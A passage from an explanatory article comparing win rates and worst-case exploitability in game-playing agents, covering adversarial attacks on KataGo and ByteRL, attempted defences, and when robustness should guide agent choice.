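Li and colleagues then computed exploitability in three small games, including Leduc poker and liar's dice. The new search procedure alone reduced exploitability. In Leduc poker, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than a standard search with 1,000. Adding the parts that suggest moves and estimate positions gave the lowest exploitability in both Leduc poker and liar's dice, but adding the resampler raised it.

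| Parts written by the language model | Exploitability in Leduc poker | Exploitability in liar's dice |
|---|---|---|
| Search, move suggestions and position estimates | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| The same parts and the resampler | 1.21 | 0.57 |

Li and colleagues blame the way the resampler infers the opponent's hand from their play. If it treats a bet as usually meaning a strong hand, the search will choose actions suited to facing strong hands whenever the opponent bets. That may work well against opponents who play this way, but a best response exploits the assumption by bluffing.

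In the study's tournament over the 50 training games, the new search procedures had an average rating of 509, ahead of all 15 established search methods, which scored between 492 and 507. But this tournament compares search procedures, so it can't show whether the resampler helped agents win more matches than it made them lose. Selection also acted on the three game-specific parts together, so the resampler may have survived because the other two were good. The experiment shows that selection by match results can keep a part that makes the worst case 20% to 33% worse, but not that this part caused the agents' success.

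### ByteRL and the search agent that drew level with it

Collectible card games are too large for any of these exact calculations. In Legends of Code and Magic, a game designed for AI research, each player builds a 30-card deck from a pool of 120 cards, then uses it in a battle to reduce the opponent's health to zero. The pool is new in every game, so an agent can't memorize good decks. At the start of a battle, the opponent's hidden cards could be in about 2¹⁰¹ arrangements.

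ByteRL, a neural network from ByteDance that plays without search, won the game's last competition in 2022 by a large margin. A version for the commercial game Hearthstone beat one of China's top ten players. ByteRL's training method was supposed to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, tested how exploitable that card-game agent is. They recorded more than 125,000 battles between two copies of ByteRL and trained a new network to imitate its moves. They then trained the network by reinforcement learning to beat ByteRL. Because the network starts as an imitation of ByteRL, it has a good chance of winning some games from the outset, and it can learn from those wins. The method requires access only to ByteRL's moves, not its internal workings.

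Haluška and Schmid attacked only the battle phase and let ByteRL build the decks for both sides. An agent that played this phase perfectly would win at least half of its games on average. Their attacker won about 90% of its games against ByteRL. ByteRL was evidently not hard to beat, even though it had won a competition by a large margin.

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built a rival agent and measured both its head-to-head win rate and its worst-case exploitability. The agent adds search to a network that imitates the competition's runner-up. Before each turn, it considers many complete plans. It samples possible sets of hidden cards, which Rubin calls worlds, simulates the opponent's reply in each and estimates the resulting position. It then plays the plan with the best average estimate.

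This kind of search is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, because it evaluates each possible deal as if the hidden cards were known. One might therefore expect it to win more matches but also to have new weaknesses.

In the official competition software, with its time limit of 200 milliseconds per move, the strictest version of the agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, with a 95% interval of 50.37% to 52.33%. That is a lead of about 9 Elo points. The same network without search won only 26.8%. (The agent used more memory than the competition allowed, so it could not have entered.)

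Rubin then repeated Haluška and Schmid's attack. The attacker's win rate against ByteRL settled at 90.1%, almost exactly the earlier result. Against two versions of the search agent, it settled at 61.9% and 69.3%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker averaged 0.80 points a game against ByteRL, and 0.24 and 0.39 against the two versions of the search agent.

Rubin lists a match result next to each attack, but the agents did not use the same settings in both tests.

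| Search agent | Settings in matches | Win rate against ByteRL | Settings under attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 64 worlds, no assumption about the opponent's deck | 50.5% | 16 worlds, opponent's deck known | 61.9% |
| Second version | 64 worlds, deck guessed from the runner-up's choices | 56.6% | 64 worlds, opponent's deck known | 69.3% |

In the table, the version that did better against ByteRL was also easier to exploit, but this isn't enough evidence of another reversal. The first version searched four times as many worlds in its matches as it did under attack, and both versions knew the opponent's deck only under attack. Rubin also trained just one attacker against each agent, and training a second attacker could easily produce a different order.

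The comparison with ByteRL is better supported, because both versions of the search agent outperformed ByteRL under attack, by 21 and 28 percentage points. However, the attacks used only 32 fixed decks and left out deck building. The agent that won 51.35% of its games searched up to 384 worlds without knowing the opponent's deck. Nobody has attacked that agent, and Rubin expects it to be more exploitable than the attacked versions. An attacker's winnings are also only a lower bound on exploitability, so the search agents may have weaknesses that this attack missed, perhaps because the attack was originally designed for ByteRL.

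Win rate would have given a developer very little basis for choosing between ByteRL and the search agent. It took 10,000 games to establish that the search agent was ahead, and a slightly faster or slower computer might have changed the result. However, the attack on ByteRL passed a 90% win rate within 50 rounds of training, while the attacks on the search agents levelled off far below that after 250 rounds.

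## Go agents with superhuman results that lose to weak opponents

Haluška and Schmid's attacker began as an imitation of ByteRL, so it could play the card game before it learned to exploit ByteRL. Other attackers win with play that would lose to almost any other opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes several in simulated sports, where neural networks trained by self-play controlled humanoid figures. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it, with less than 3% as much practice as the runner had. The new blocker won 86% of its games without learning to block. It fell down and waved its limbs, and the runner usually fell over too.

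Gleave and colleagues call such an attacker an adversarial policy. To find out how this one worked, they hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker almost every time but lost to an ordinary blocker more often than the sighted runner did, so which runner looked better depended on the blocker.

These runners were much clumsier than people, so the weakness might have come from poor play in general. Attacks on the best Go programs could test that explanation, because those programs are far stronger than any human.

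### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that its strongest network at the time played like one of Europe's top 100 players without any search, and much better than any human with 4,096 visits per move. (In each visit, the search examines one more position.)

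Wang and colleagues already knew that KataGo had weaknesses, since perfect play in Go is infeasible. A high win rate against KataGo would have meant little on its own, because a better Go player or a longer search could also achieve it. They therefore tracked how much compute the attacker used and looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. An attacker that fits this pattern must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

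During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights. The training resembled Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero. The attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. Before each move, the attacker usually searched for 600 visits, using KataGo's network without search to predict replies. It learned only from positions on its own turns, so that it didn't simply learn to imitate KataGo. Its opponents also grew stronger in two ways instead of one, first through later KataGo checkpoints and then through more search with the latest checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's full search at every reply, which is more accurate but takes far more compute.

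The attacker starts as a random network and loses almost every game at first. It can still learn from these losses because it uses KataGo's training method, which teaches the network to predict the winner and details such as which player will end up owning each point on the board.

### The pass exploit

Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search.

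The attacker won by claiming one corner of the board and scattering stones over the rest. KataGo's network treated the scattered stones as dead and passed, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. KataGo had trained with the same kind of scoring rule that the attack on AlphaZero exploited, so it got no points for the areas that contained the attacker's stones.

Letting KataGo search with just eight visits cut the attacker's win rate to 15%, but the attacker still won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search in full.

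Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. In direct play against the original, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games when neither used search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Both results are below 50% by more than the margin of error and correspond to a deficit of about 30 Elo points, although Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong. A developer choosing by head-to-head results would therefore have rejected the patch. That would be a serious mistake for an agent meant to play without search, but reasonable for one that always searches deeply.

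### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched version of KataGo. The new attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker trained against progressively stronger opponents, up to one using 131,072 visits per move, and found a strategy that does not rely on passing.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often the estimate falls only one move before KataGo loses the whole ring. A human player would see the threat much earlier.

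The original KataGo, without the patch, was just as vulnerable.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates have margins of error of 11 to 12 percentage points, so the difference between them could be chance, but the decline from 97.3% is real. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, and ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

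These win rates alone are less surprising than they look, because even a strong Go agent can be maximally exploitable. Wang and colleagues also provided evidence that an attacker could find a reliable way to win with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo.

The attack did not work equally well on all versions of KataGo. An attacker that beat the latest network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against an earlier one. Attackers from the stage of training that targeted the earliest checkpoint did poorly against both later ones. A developer who tests several checkpoints with one existing attacker may therefore favour a checkpoint only because the attacker was trained against a different one.

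### Amateurs beat the attacker

Wang and colleagues found the cycle they were looking for, in which KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. They ran the attacker on a public Go server for a month, and even novices could beat it.

Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle. Based only on the result at 4,096 visits, the Elo formula would rate the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade in games like Go as players improved, and Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against that expectation.

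Adding the attacker to a large pool of test opponents barely changes an agent's average win rate. In a pool of KataGo's 958 networks, losing every game to one additional opponent would lower a network's average by at most about 0.1 percentage points. A developer would notice the losses much more easily in the table of results against each opponent.

### Other programs and human players

The attacker trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played another program. It still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against either.

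People were much better at transferring the exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

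For the original attack, finding the weakness required thousands of GPU-days and unlimited access to KataGo's network, but opponents could then exploit it without either. Keeping an agent's network secret therefore offers little protection if a similar agent is public.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later added positions that online players had found, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits.

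But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the newer networks, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones. It won 7 of 40 games when the network used 100,000 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence further and tried two others. They wanted an agent that doesn't lose through blunders a human would avoid, takes a lot of resources to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. In a game like Go, these standards are more useful than the exact definition because an agent could meet them without having zero exploitability.

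Training KataGo on positions from the cyclic attack did not stop retrained attackers from winning most of their games. Tseng and colleagues first attacked KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, which had trained on cyclic positions for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo's developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another retrained attacker won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Overall, retraining raised the attacker's win rate against the defended program from 0% back up to as much as 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence.

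They also trained an attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, to encourage it to find a different one. After training with 6% as much compute as KataGo, it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. One of the network's inputs even marks such moves as illegal. This attack works less well than the cyclic ones when KataGo searches deeply.

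The second defence alternates between training the network and training its attacker, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and its cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, the network trains until it stops improving against the current attacker, then the attacker trains against the improved network. The network plays 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. This is a far larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's developers used, and Tseng and colleagues accepted that it might weaken the network's ordinary play somewhat.

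Each network learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, and all the earlier ones, as long as it used at least 16 visits. But the attacker trained against the final network won 42% of its games when the network used 65,536 visits and 90% when the network used fewer. That attacker had used 26% as much compute as the network. Another new attacker, which had seen none of the intermediate rounds, used less than 5% as much compute as the network and won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

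A failed attack can also make a network look more robust than it is. The networks from intermediate rounds five, six and eight lost relatively few games to the attackers trained against them, so a developer comparing those results might have released one of the three. But the last attacker beat all three, even when the networks searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers got stuck during training and that these networks were no more robust than the final one.

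KataGo and most of its rivals use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, covering more of the board with each layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

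The transformer agent is estimated to reach the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was slower to train than a convolutional network, and weaker with the same amount of search. A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

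The convolutional design is therefore not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which may never force an agent to learn to judge these rings. This is plausible, but the transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a more general weakness of neural networks.

### How much the defences helped

| Defended agent | Attack | Agent's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
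|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
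| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't rank the defences. For example, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% between May and December 2023, but this doesn't show that KataGo became easier to exploit, because the second attacker was a further-trained version of the first.

Still, the defences helped. Attacks that had won almost every game became nearly harmless, and retraining an attacker took more compute for each percentage point of win rate than before. The undefended network lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, while the newly trained attacker in the eighth row won 4% at the same number of visits, and more training no longer helped it. Tseng and colleagues point out that defending against one known attack takes little compute compared with finding it. In their nine rounds, training the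 attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

Several of the win rates in the table are below 50%, too low to give a useful lower bound on exploitability. Yet a superhuman agent that loses 42% of its games to such a crude strategy has a serious problem. Tseng and colleagues' first standard, that the agent should not make blunders a human would avoid, captures this problem better than exploitability does. To a human, the new versions of the cyclic attack differ only slightly from the old one and are no harder to stop. The networks apparently learned to recognise only particular rings, so the attackers could use others.

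### The human results of 2026

In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had defeated KataGo in a three-game series in Seoul in July. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, but had a two-stone handicap in all three, meaning two stones were on the board before KataGo's first move.

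According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a match report in a Guangzhou newspaper, the handicap was worth about 17 points. The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin won by playing ordinary Go cautiously. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, choosing a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a summary of Korean coverage by the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes the third game as having no major fighting in the middle. Shin had planned to avoid battles and hold on to territory, and won that game by 11.5 points.

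These margins are smaller than the handicap, so KataGo outscored Shin by roughly 12 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, KataGo seems to be far ahead and then loses a huge group all at once. KataGo may have had a milder weakness, though. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned commentary, quotes Shin as saying that the AI won't take risky gambles even when it is behind. That would be a disadvantage for a program that starts every game 17 points down, but it's hard to confirm from three games.

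The result was still impressive. Lantz writes in *go lives* that FineArt wins around 90% of casual online games where professionals get two stones. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. Shin was stronger than most of those professionals and had much more time to think, so the true odds were probably better.

The match is much better evidence of KataGo's usual strength than of its worst case. Shin needed a head start of two stones, while Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine. The programs and their settings differed, but a difference of eleven stones is enormous. Pelrine's earlier win also means that Shin was the first person to beat KataGo only if one counts just official matches.

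In August 2026, Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an account of the livestream by the Chinese business outlet 三言财经, the player makes messy, poor-looking moves, and the program follows along and eventually loses. Ke called this a bug that had nothing to do with real strength, and said people could win this way even after giving the program nine stones.

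Ke credited researchers who had set a very weak AI against a strong one. That detail and the nine stones closely match what Wang and colleagues reported, so Ke was most likely describing the cyclic exploit rather than a new discovery. The account mentions no new games and doesn't say which version of any program the method beats. It is weak evidence about the KataGo networks of late 2026, which have had two more years of training than the latest network Tseng and colleagues attacked. Ke also claimed that knowing about the bug in 2017 would have guaranteed a win against AlphaGo. That may be right, since many similar programs share the weakness, but DeepMind retired AlphaGo that year.

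### What public play can find

A developer who lacks the resources to train an attacker could let the public look for weaknesses instead. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play online against OpenAI Five for four days. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 as a team of five and had just beaten the reigning world champions. OpenAI reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 public games. The 42 losses came from only 29 of the 3,193 teams, so some teams must have beaten it more than once.

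If every game had carried the same 0.6% risk of a loss, few teams would have beaten OpenAI Five more than once. The overall win rate is a poor guide to how it would do in a rematch against the teams that did, and a developer would learn more from replaying their games than from another thousand wins against other teams. The repeated wins don't prove that these teams had found a blind spot, because the teams may just have been very good at Dota.

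Weaknesses can also go unnoticed in public play. Go players had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and many professionals studied with it every day. Players had little reason to try such bad moves, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness before the trained attackers did.

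## When worst-case performance should decide the choice

For years, KataGo lost hardly any games because of its weaknesses, since nobody exploited them. Whether a developer should give up some strength in ordinary play to avoid such a weakness depends on how often opponents will exploit it and how much they will win when they do.

### The break-even share of attackers

Suppose a developer has to choose between a robust agent and one that does better in ordinary games. Against an attacker who has adapted to whichever agent the developer releases, the robust agent scores A points more per game. Against everyone else, it scores B points less. If a share p of future games is against attackers, the robust agent is the better choice when

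p × A > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (A + B)

A perfect opponent wins 305.0 mbb/g from the ten-bucket poker agent trained with CFR and 92.6 from the one trained with CFR-BR, so A is 212.4. In direct play, CFR-BR loses 23.9 mbb/g to CFR. If ordinary opponents play like the CFR agent, which would tie with a copy of itself, B is 23.9. The break-even share of attackers is then 23.9 / 236.3, or about 10%. With 5% attackers, the CFR agent would lose an average of 15 mbb/g and the CFR-BR agent 27. With 20%, CFR would lose 61 and CFR-BR 38.

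The break-even share also depends on who the ordinary opponents are. When Johanson and colleagues played both agents against Hyperborean, CFR-BR lost only about 12 mbb/g more than CFR. If all ordinary opponents played like Hyperborean, the break-even share would be about 5%.

Few real attackers would win as much as a perfect opponent, and a weaker attacker raises the break-even share. The table is based on an attacker that wins the same fraction of each agent's exploitability.

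| Fraction of exploitability the attacker wins | CFR-BR's advantage under attack (mbb/g) | Break-even share of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 212 | 10% |
| 50% | 106 | 18% |
| 25% | 53 | 31% |
| 10% | 21 | 53% |

That assumption probably favours CFR-BR too much. In *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, Davis (2015) trained a CFR agent and a CFR-BR agent in the same abstraction of limit hold'em. Davis then computed best responses to both agents at several levels of abstraction, from very coarse to none. The abstractions used for the best responses grouped hands by a different method from the agents' abstraction, so that they would not favour the CFR agent.

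The unrestricted attacker won far less from CFR-BR, as expected. But an attacker whose abstraction was about twice the size of the agents' still won more from CFR-BR than from CFR, and the gap widened as the attackers got weaker. A is negative against such attackers, so CFR-BR would be the worse choice no matter how many there were. Opponents much weaker than a perfect one could win nearly as much as it could from CFR-BR, but only very complex opponents came close to winning the most that CFR could lose.

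At the other extreme, a robust agent may be no weaker in ordinary play. Rubin's search agent roughly matched ByteRL head-to-head, and one version did 28 percentage points better under attack. With B near zero, even rare attackers would be enough to favor the robust agent. However, the version tested under attack had different settings. If it were five points weaker than ByteRL in ordinary games, the break-even share of attackers would be 15%.

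### Conditions that favour the worst case

Developers seldom know p, but they often know things about the agent's future use that make it larger or smaller.

Opponents are more likely to become attackers if they can study a fixed agent. *VGC-Bench* trained attackers for 3 million steps against each Pokémon agent, starting from a network trained by imitation. Strong human players also needed repeated games to adapt. An agent that people download as a practice partner will therefore face more attackers than one that plays each opponent once.

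Exploits that are easy to copy raise p even if few people could discover them. Ke Jie's livestream advice on beating Go programs, which 三言财经 reported, reached a whole audience at once. Anyone who learns a reliable exploit can also repeat it, which raises p further because p is a share of games, not of opponents. If 1% of an agent's opponents know an exploit and each of them plays 20 times as many games as a typical opponent, attackers account for 17% of all games, which is above the 10% break-even share in the poker example.

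The formula counts every point equally, which is wrong if a loss to an attacker does extra damage. If each point lost to an attacker matters ten times as much as an ordinary point, the break-even share in the poker example falls from 10% to about 1%. Suppose a company offers a large prize to anyone who beats its Go program. Ordinary players have almost no chance against any superhuman program, so another 100 Elo points would save the company almost nothing. Its main risk is a player who knows an exploit.

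Slow patching also increases p. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's early 2024 patch cut the gift attacker's win rate to zero in 200 games against the May network, and a cyclic attacker's to 3%. But after 293 more GPU-days of training, an older cyclic attacker won 75% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Even temporary patches can change the decision. Suppose one new exploit appears each year, and attackers use it in 20% of games until it is fixed. If the developer takes three months to fix it, attackers account for 5% of games over the year. If the agent's product never gets updates, the share stays at 20%.

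Finally, when the developer has no idea who the opponents will be, it helps to compare the consequences of each possible mistake. In the poker example, choosing CFR-BR gives up about 24 mbb/g if no attacker appears, while choosing CFR gives up as much as 212 mbb/g if every opponent is an attacker. Li and colleagues warn that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit flaws peculiar to those opponents.

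### Conditions that favour ordinary results

An agent whose strategy is private is harder to attack because opponents have to learn its weaknesses by playing against it. Davis and colleagues doubt that developers need to worry about anyone learning to exploit such an agent fully.

The speed of this learning depends on the method. Davis used a quick attack called frequentist best response, which plays many hands against the target, builds a model of its strategy and computes a best response to the model. It began to beat a CFR agent with an exploitability of 282 mbb/g after fewer than 100,000 hands. A computer with a copy of the agent can do this in less than a minute. A person playing 200 hands an hour would need up to 500 hours.

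The number of games matters for the same reason. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, point out that opponents in large games usually meet too few times to learn much about each other. The paper covers 17 programs from the 2010 poker competition whose developers had described their methods. Fifteen played a fixed strategy throughout, and only two made some attempt to exploit their opponents. A developer entering that competition had good reason to choose an agent by its match results, but the same agent might be a bad choice for a website where people can play it every day for years.

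Against opponents known to be weak, an equilibrium strategy may win much less than a strategy that exploits their mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to take advantage of poor play. In Leduc poker, the agent gained most over a baseline agent against the most exploitable opponents, such as a player who bets and raises recklessly. Against very cautious players, there was little to gain. A developer whose agent will mostly play beginners would want those extra winnings.

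*AlphaExploitem* also reports that the agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, and presents this as a sign that the agent kept its basic strength while exploiting weak players. The result is reassuring about how the agent would do against ordinary strong opponents, but it is little evidence of how exploitable the agent is.

These conditions can change after release. A private agent may leak, and an opponent who was expected to play ten games may play a thousand. It would be a mistake to rely on a single estimate of p, based on the opponents in a beta test, for the life of the agent.

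### The objection that the worst case may be hard to find

Ganzfried et al. and Davis et al. object more generally to exploitability because it assumes an opponent who knows the agent's full strategy and can work out a best response to it. In limit hold'em, no opponent could finish that calculation between hands.

Exploitability measures the most an opponent can win from a player, but not how easy the player's weakness is to find. Davis shows this by comparing two very bad poker players. One who always raises is almost five times as exploitable as one who always folds. But an opponent can win the maximum from the folder just by not folding first, while winning the maximum from the raiser takes the right sequence of actions for each hand.

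Davis also cites an experiment by Waugh with a pool of Leduc poker agents. The correlation between exploitability and the agents' ranking was only 0.15 when Waugh ranked them by average winnings, and 0.30 when the worst agent dropped out after each round. Domination value correlated much more strongly with these rankings, at 0.84 and 0.87. It is the most an agent can lose to any opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, so it reflects mistakes that lose chips even against opponents who aren't trying to exploit them. However, computing it is at least as hard as solving the game.

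These correlations are good evidence against using exploitability to predict tournament results, but much weaker evidence against using it to prepare for attackers, because the agents in Waugh's pool did not adapt to each other.

### Attackers of increasing strength

Davis and colleagues propose testing each agent against a series of attackers, from a fixed opponent to a perfect one. They describe an attacker as a function f that takes the agent's strategy and returns a reply. If the agent plays π₁ in seat 1, its score against this attacker is u₁(π₁, f(π₁)).

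Not every such function is a sensible attacker. Davis and colleagues call f a pretty-good response if, for every pair of strategies π₁ and π₁′,

u₂(π₁, f(π₁)) ≥ u₂(π₁, f(π₁′))

In other words, an attacker facing π₁ does at least as well by replying to π₁ as by replying to some other strategy π₁′. The agent is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as its score against an opponent that uses f but has a mistaken idea of how the agent plays.

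Davis shows that any pretty-good response means choosing the best reply from a fixed set of strategies. Both criteria for comparing agents are then special cases of this choice.

| Strategies the attacker can choose from | What the agent's score measures |
|---|---|
| A single strategy | Head-to-head result against that opponent |
| The members of an opponent pool | Worst result within the pool |
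| Every strategy that fits an abstraction | Worst case against opponents with that abstraction |
| Every strategy in the game | Worst case, and so exploitability |

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends comparing agents using one exploiter with the same algorithm and settings. Keeping the settings the same is sensible, but Davis and colleagues explain why a single exploiter may not be enough. A strong one might win the maximum from two agents even though one is harder to exploit, and a weak one might fail against both. A series of exploiters is more likely to include one that gets different results against the two agents.

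A developer can also train an agent to do well against a particular attacker. Davis and colleagues' algorithm, CFR-f, generalizes CFR-BR. In each iteration, the attacker uses a response function, f, to reply to the agent's current strategy, and the agent updates its strategy by CFR. If f is a "pretty-good response", the score of the agent's average strategy approaches the best possible against that attacker.

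The proof is short. Write u for the agent's score, πᵗ for its strategy in iteration t, π̄ for its average strategy, π* for the best possible strategy against this attacker and ε for the agent's average regret. Taking averages over all iterations,

u(π*, f(π*)) ≤ average of u(π*, f(πᵗ)) ≤ average of u(πᵗ, f(πᵗ)) + ε ≤ average of u(πᵗ, f(π̄)) + ε = u(π̄, f(π̄)) + ε

The first and third inequalities hold because the agent can only benefit when a pretty-good response is to the wrong strategy. The second follows from the definition of regret. As CFR drives ε toward zero, π̄ becomes as good as π*.

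Davis and colleagues tested the algorithm in Leduc poker. Their attacker was UCT, a search method that tries actions in sampled games and increasingly favours those that score well. UCT comes closer to a best response with more samples, but it isn't guaranteed to be a pretty-good response, so the proof does not cover it. Davis and colleagues trained agents against UCT attackers with different numbers of samples and compared these agents with a near-equilibrium agent whose exploitability was only 0.002 bets a game.

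Agents trained against UCT with a given number of samples did better than the near-equilibrium agent against UCT attackers with that many samples or fewer, and lost only slightly to the near-equilibrium agent in direct play. But they were highly exploitable, and UCT attackers with many more samples than they had trained against could beat them.

Davis later tried the idea in a small abstraction of limit hold'em, using frequentist best response as the attacker. An agent trained against the version that sees 10,000 hands eventually did better against it than a near-equilibrium agent. But even within the abstraction, the trained agent's exploitability stayed above 1,000 mbb/g, which is higher than that of an agent that folds every hand. When the attacker was a stronger version that sees 30,000 hands, the trained agent only matched the near-equilibrium agent. With 100,000 hands it did worse,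 although it was still improving when training stopped.

These results support evaluating an agent against several attackers. They also suggest that training against only one is risky, because an agent that excels against a limited attacker can do terribly against a slightly better one.

It can also be hard to tell which attackers are strong. Davis ran UCT against the CFR agent with an exploitability of 282 mbb/g. Even after 50 million samples and more than 50 minutes, UCT lost 41 mbb/g, although frequentist best response could beat the same agent in under a minute. A developer who used only UCT might have concluded that this agent was very hard to exploit.

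### Exploits that others can copy

In Go, Tseng and colleagues measure how hard an agent is to exploit by how much compute an attack takes. They define an agent's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that beats it at a chosen rate and uses no more compute per move than the agent does. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this robustness. For a 50% win rate, the compute used to train the agent is also an upper limit, since a copy of the agent wins half of its games against the original.

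The table gives the total compute behind four cyclic attackers, including any earlier attackers they started from. The networks used 4,096 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Attacker's compute (GPU-days) | Share of the network's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |

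(Wang and colleagues had put the first attacker's share at 14%, based on a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

As with the original exploit, a human expert could copy several of the attacks on the defended networks without training anything. Thousands of GPU-days is a lot for a hobbyist, which seems to support the objection that the worst case is hard to find. But once someone publishes an exploit, p depends mainly on how many opponents want to use it and how well they can copy it.

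The objection is therefore stronger for limit hold'em than for Go. The best response to a poker agent may depend on small errors spread over an enormous number of situations, which nobody could memorize. The cyclic attack in Go is much easier to describe. The attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones, then surrounds it. Poker agents can also have easily described weaknesses, such as bad play after unfamiliar bet sizes. When an attack succeeds, the developer should find out whether a person could learn it from a few example games, which neither exploitability nor the attacker's training compute measures.

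### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

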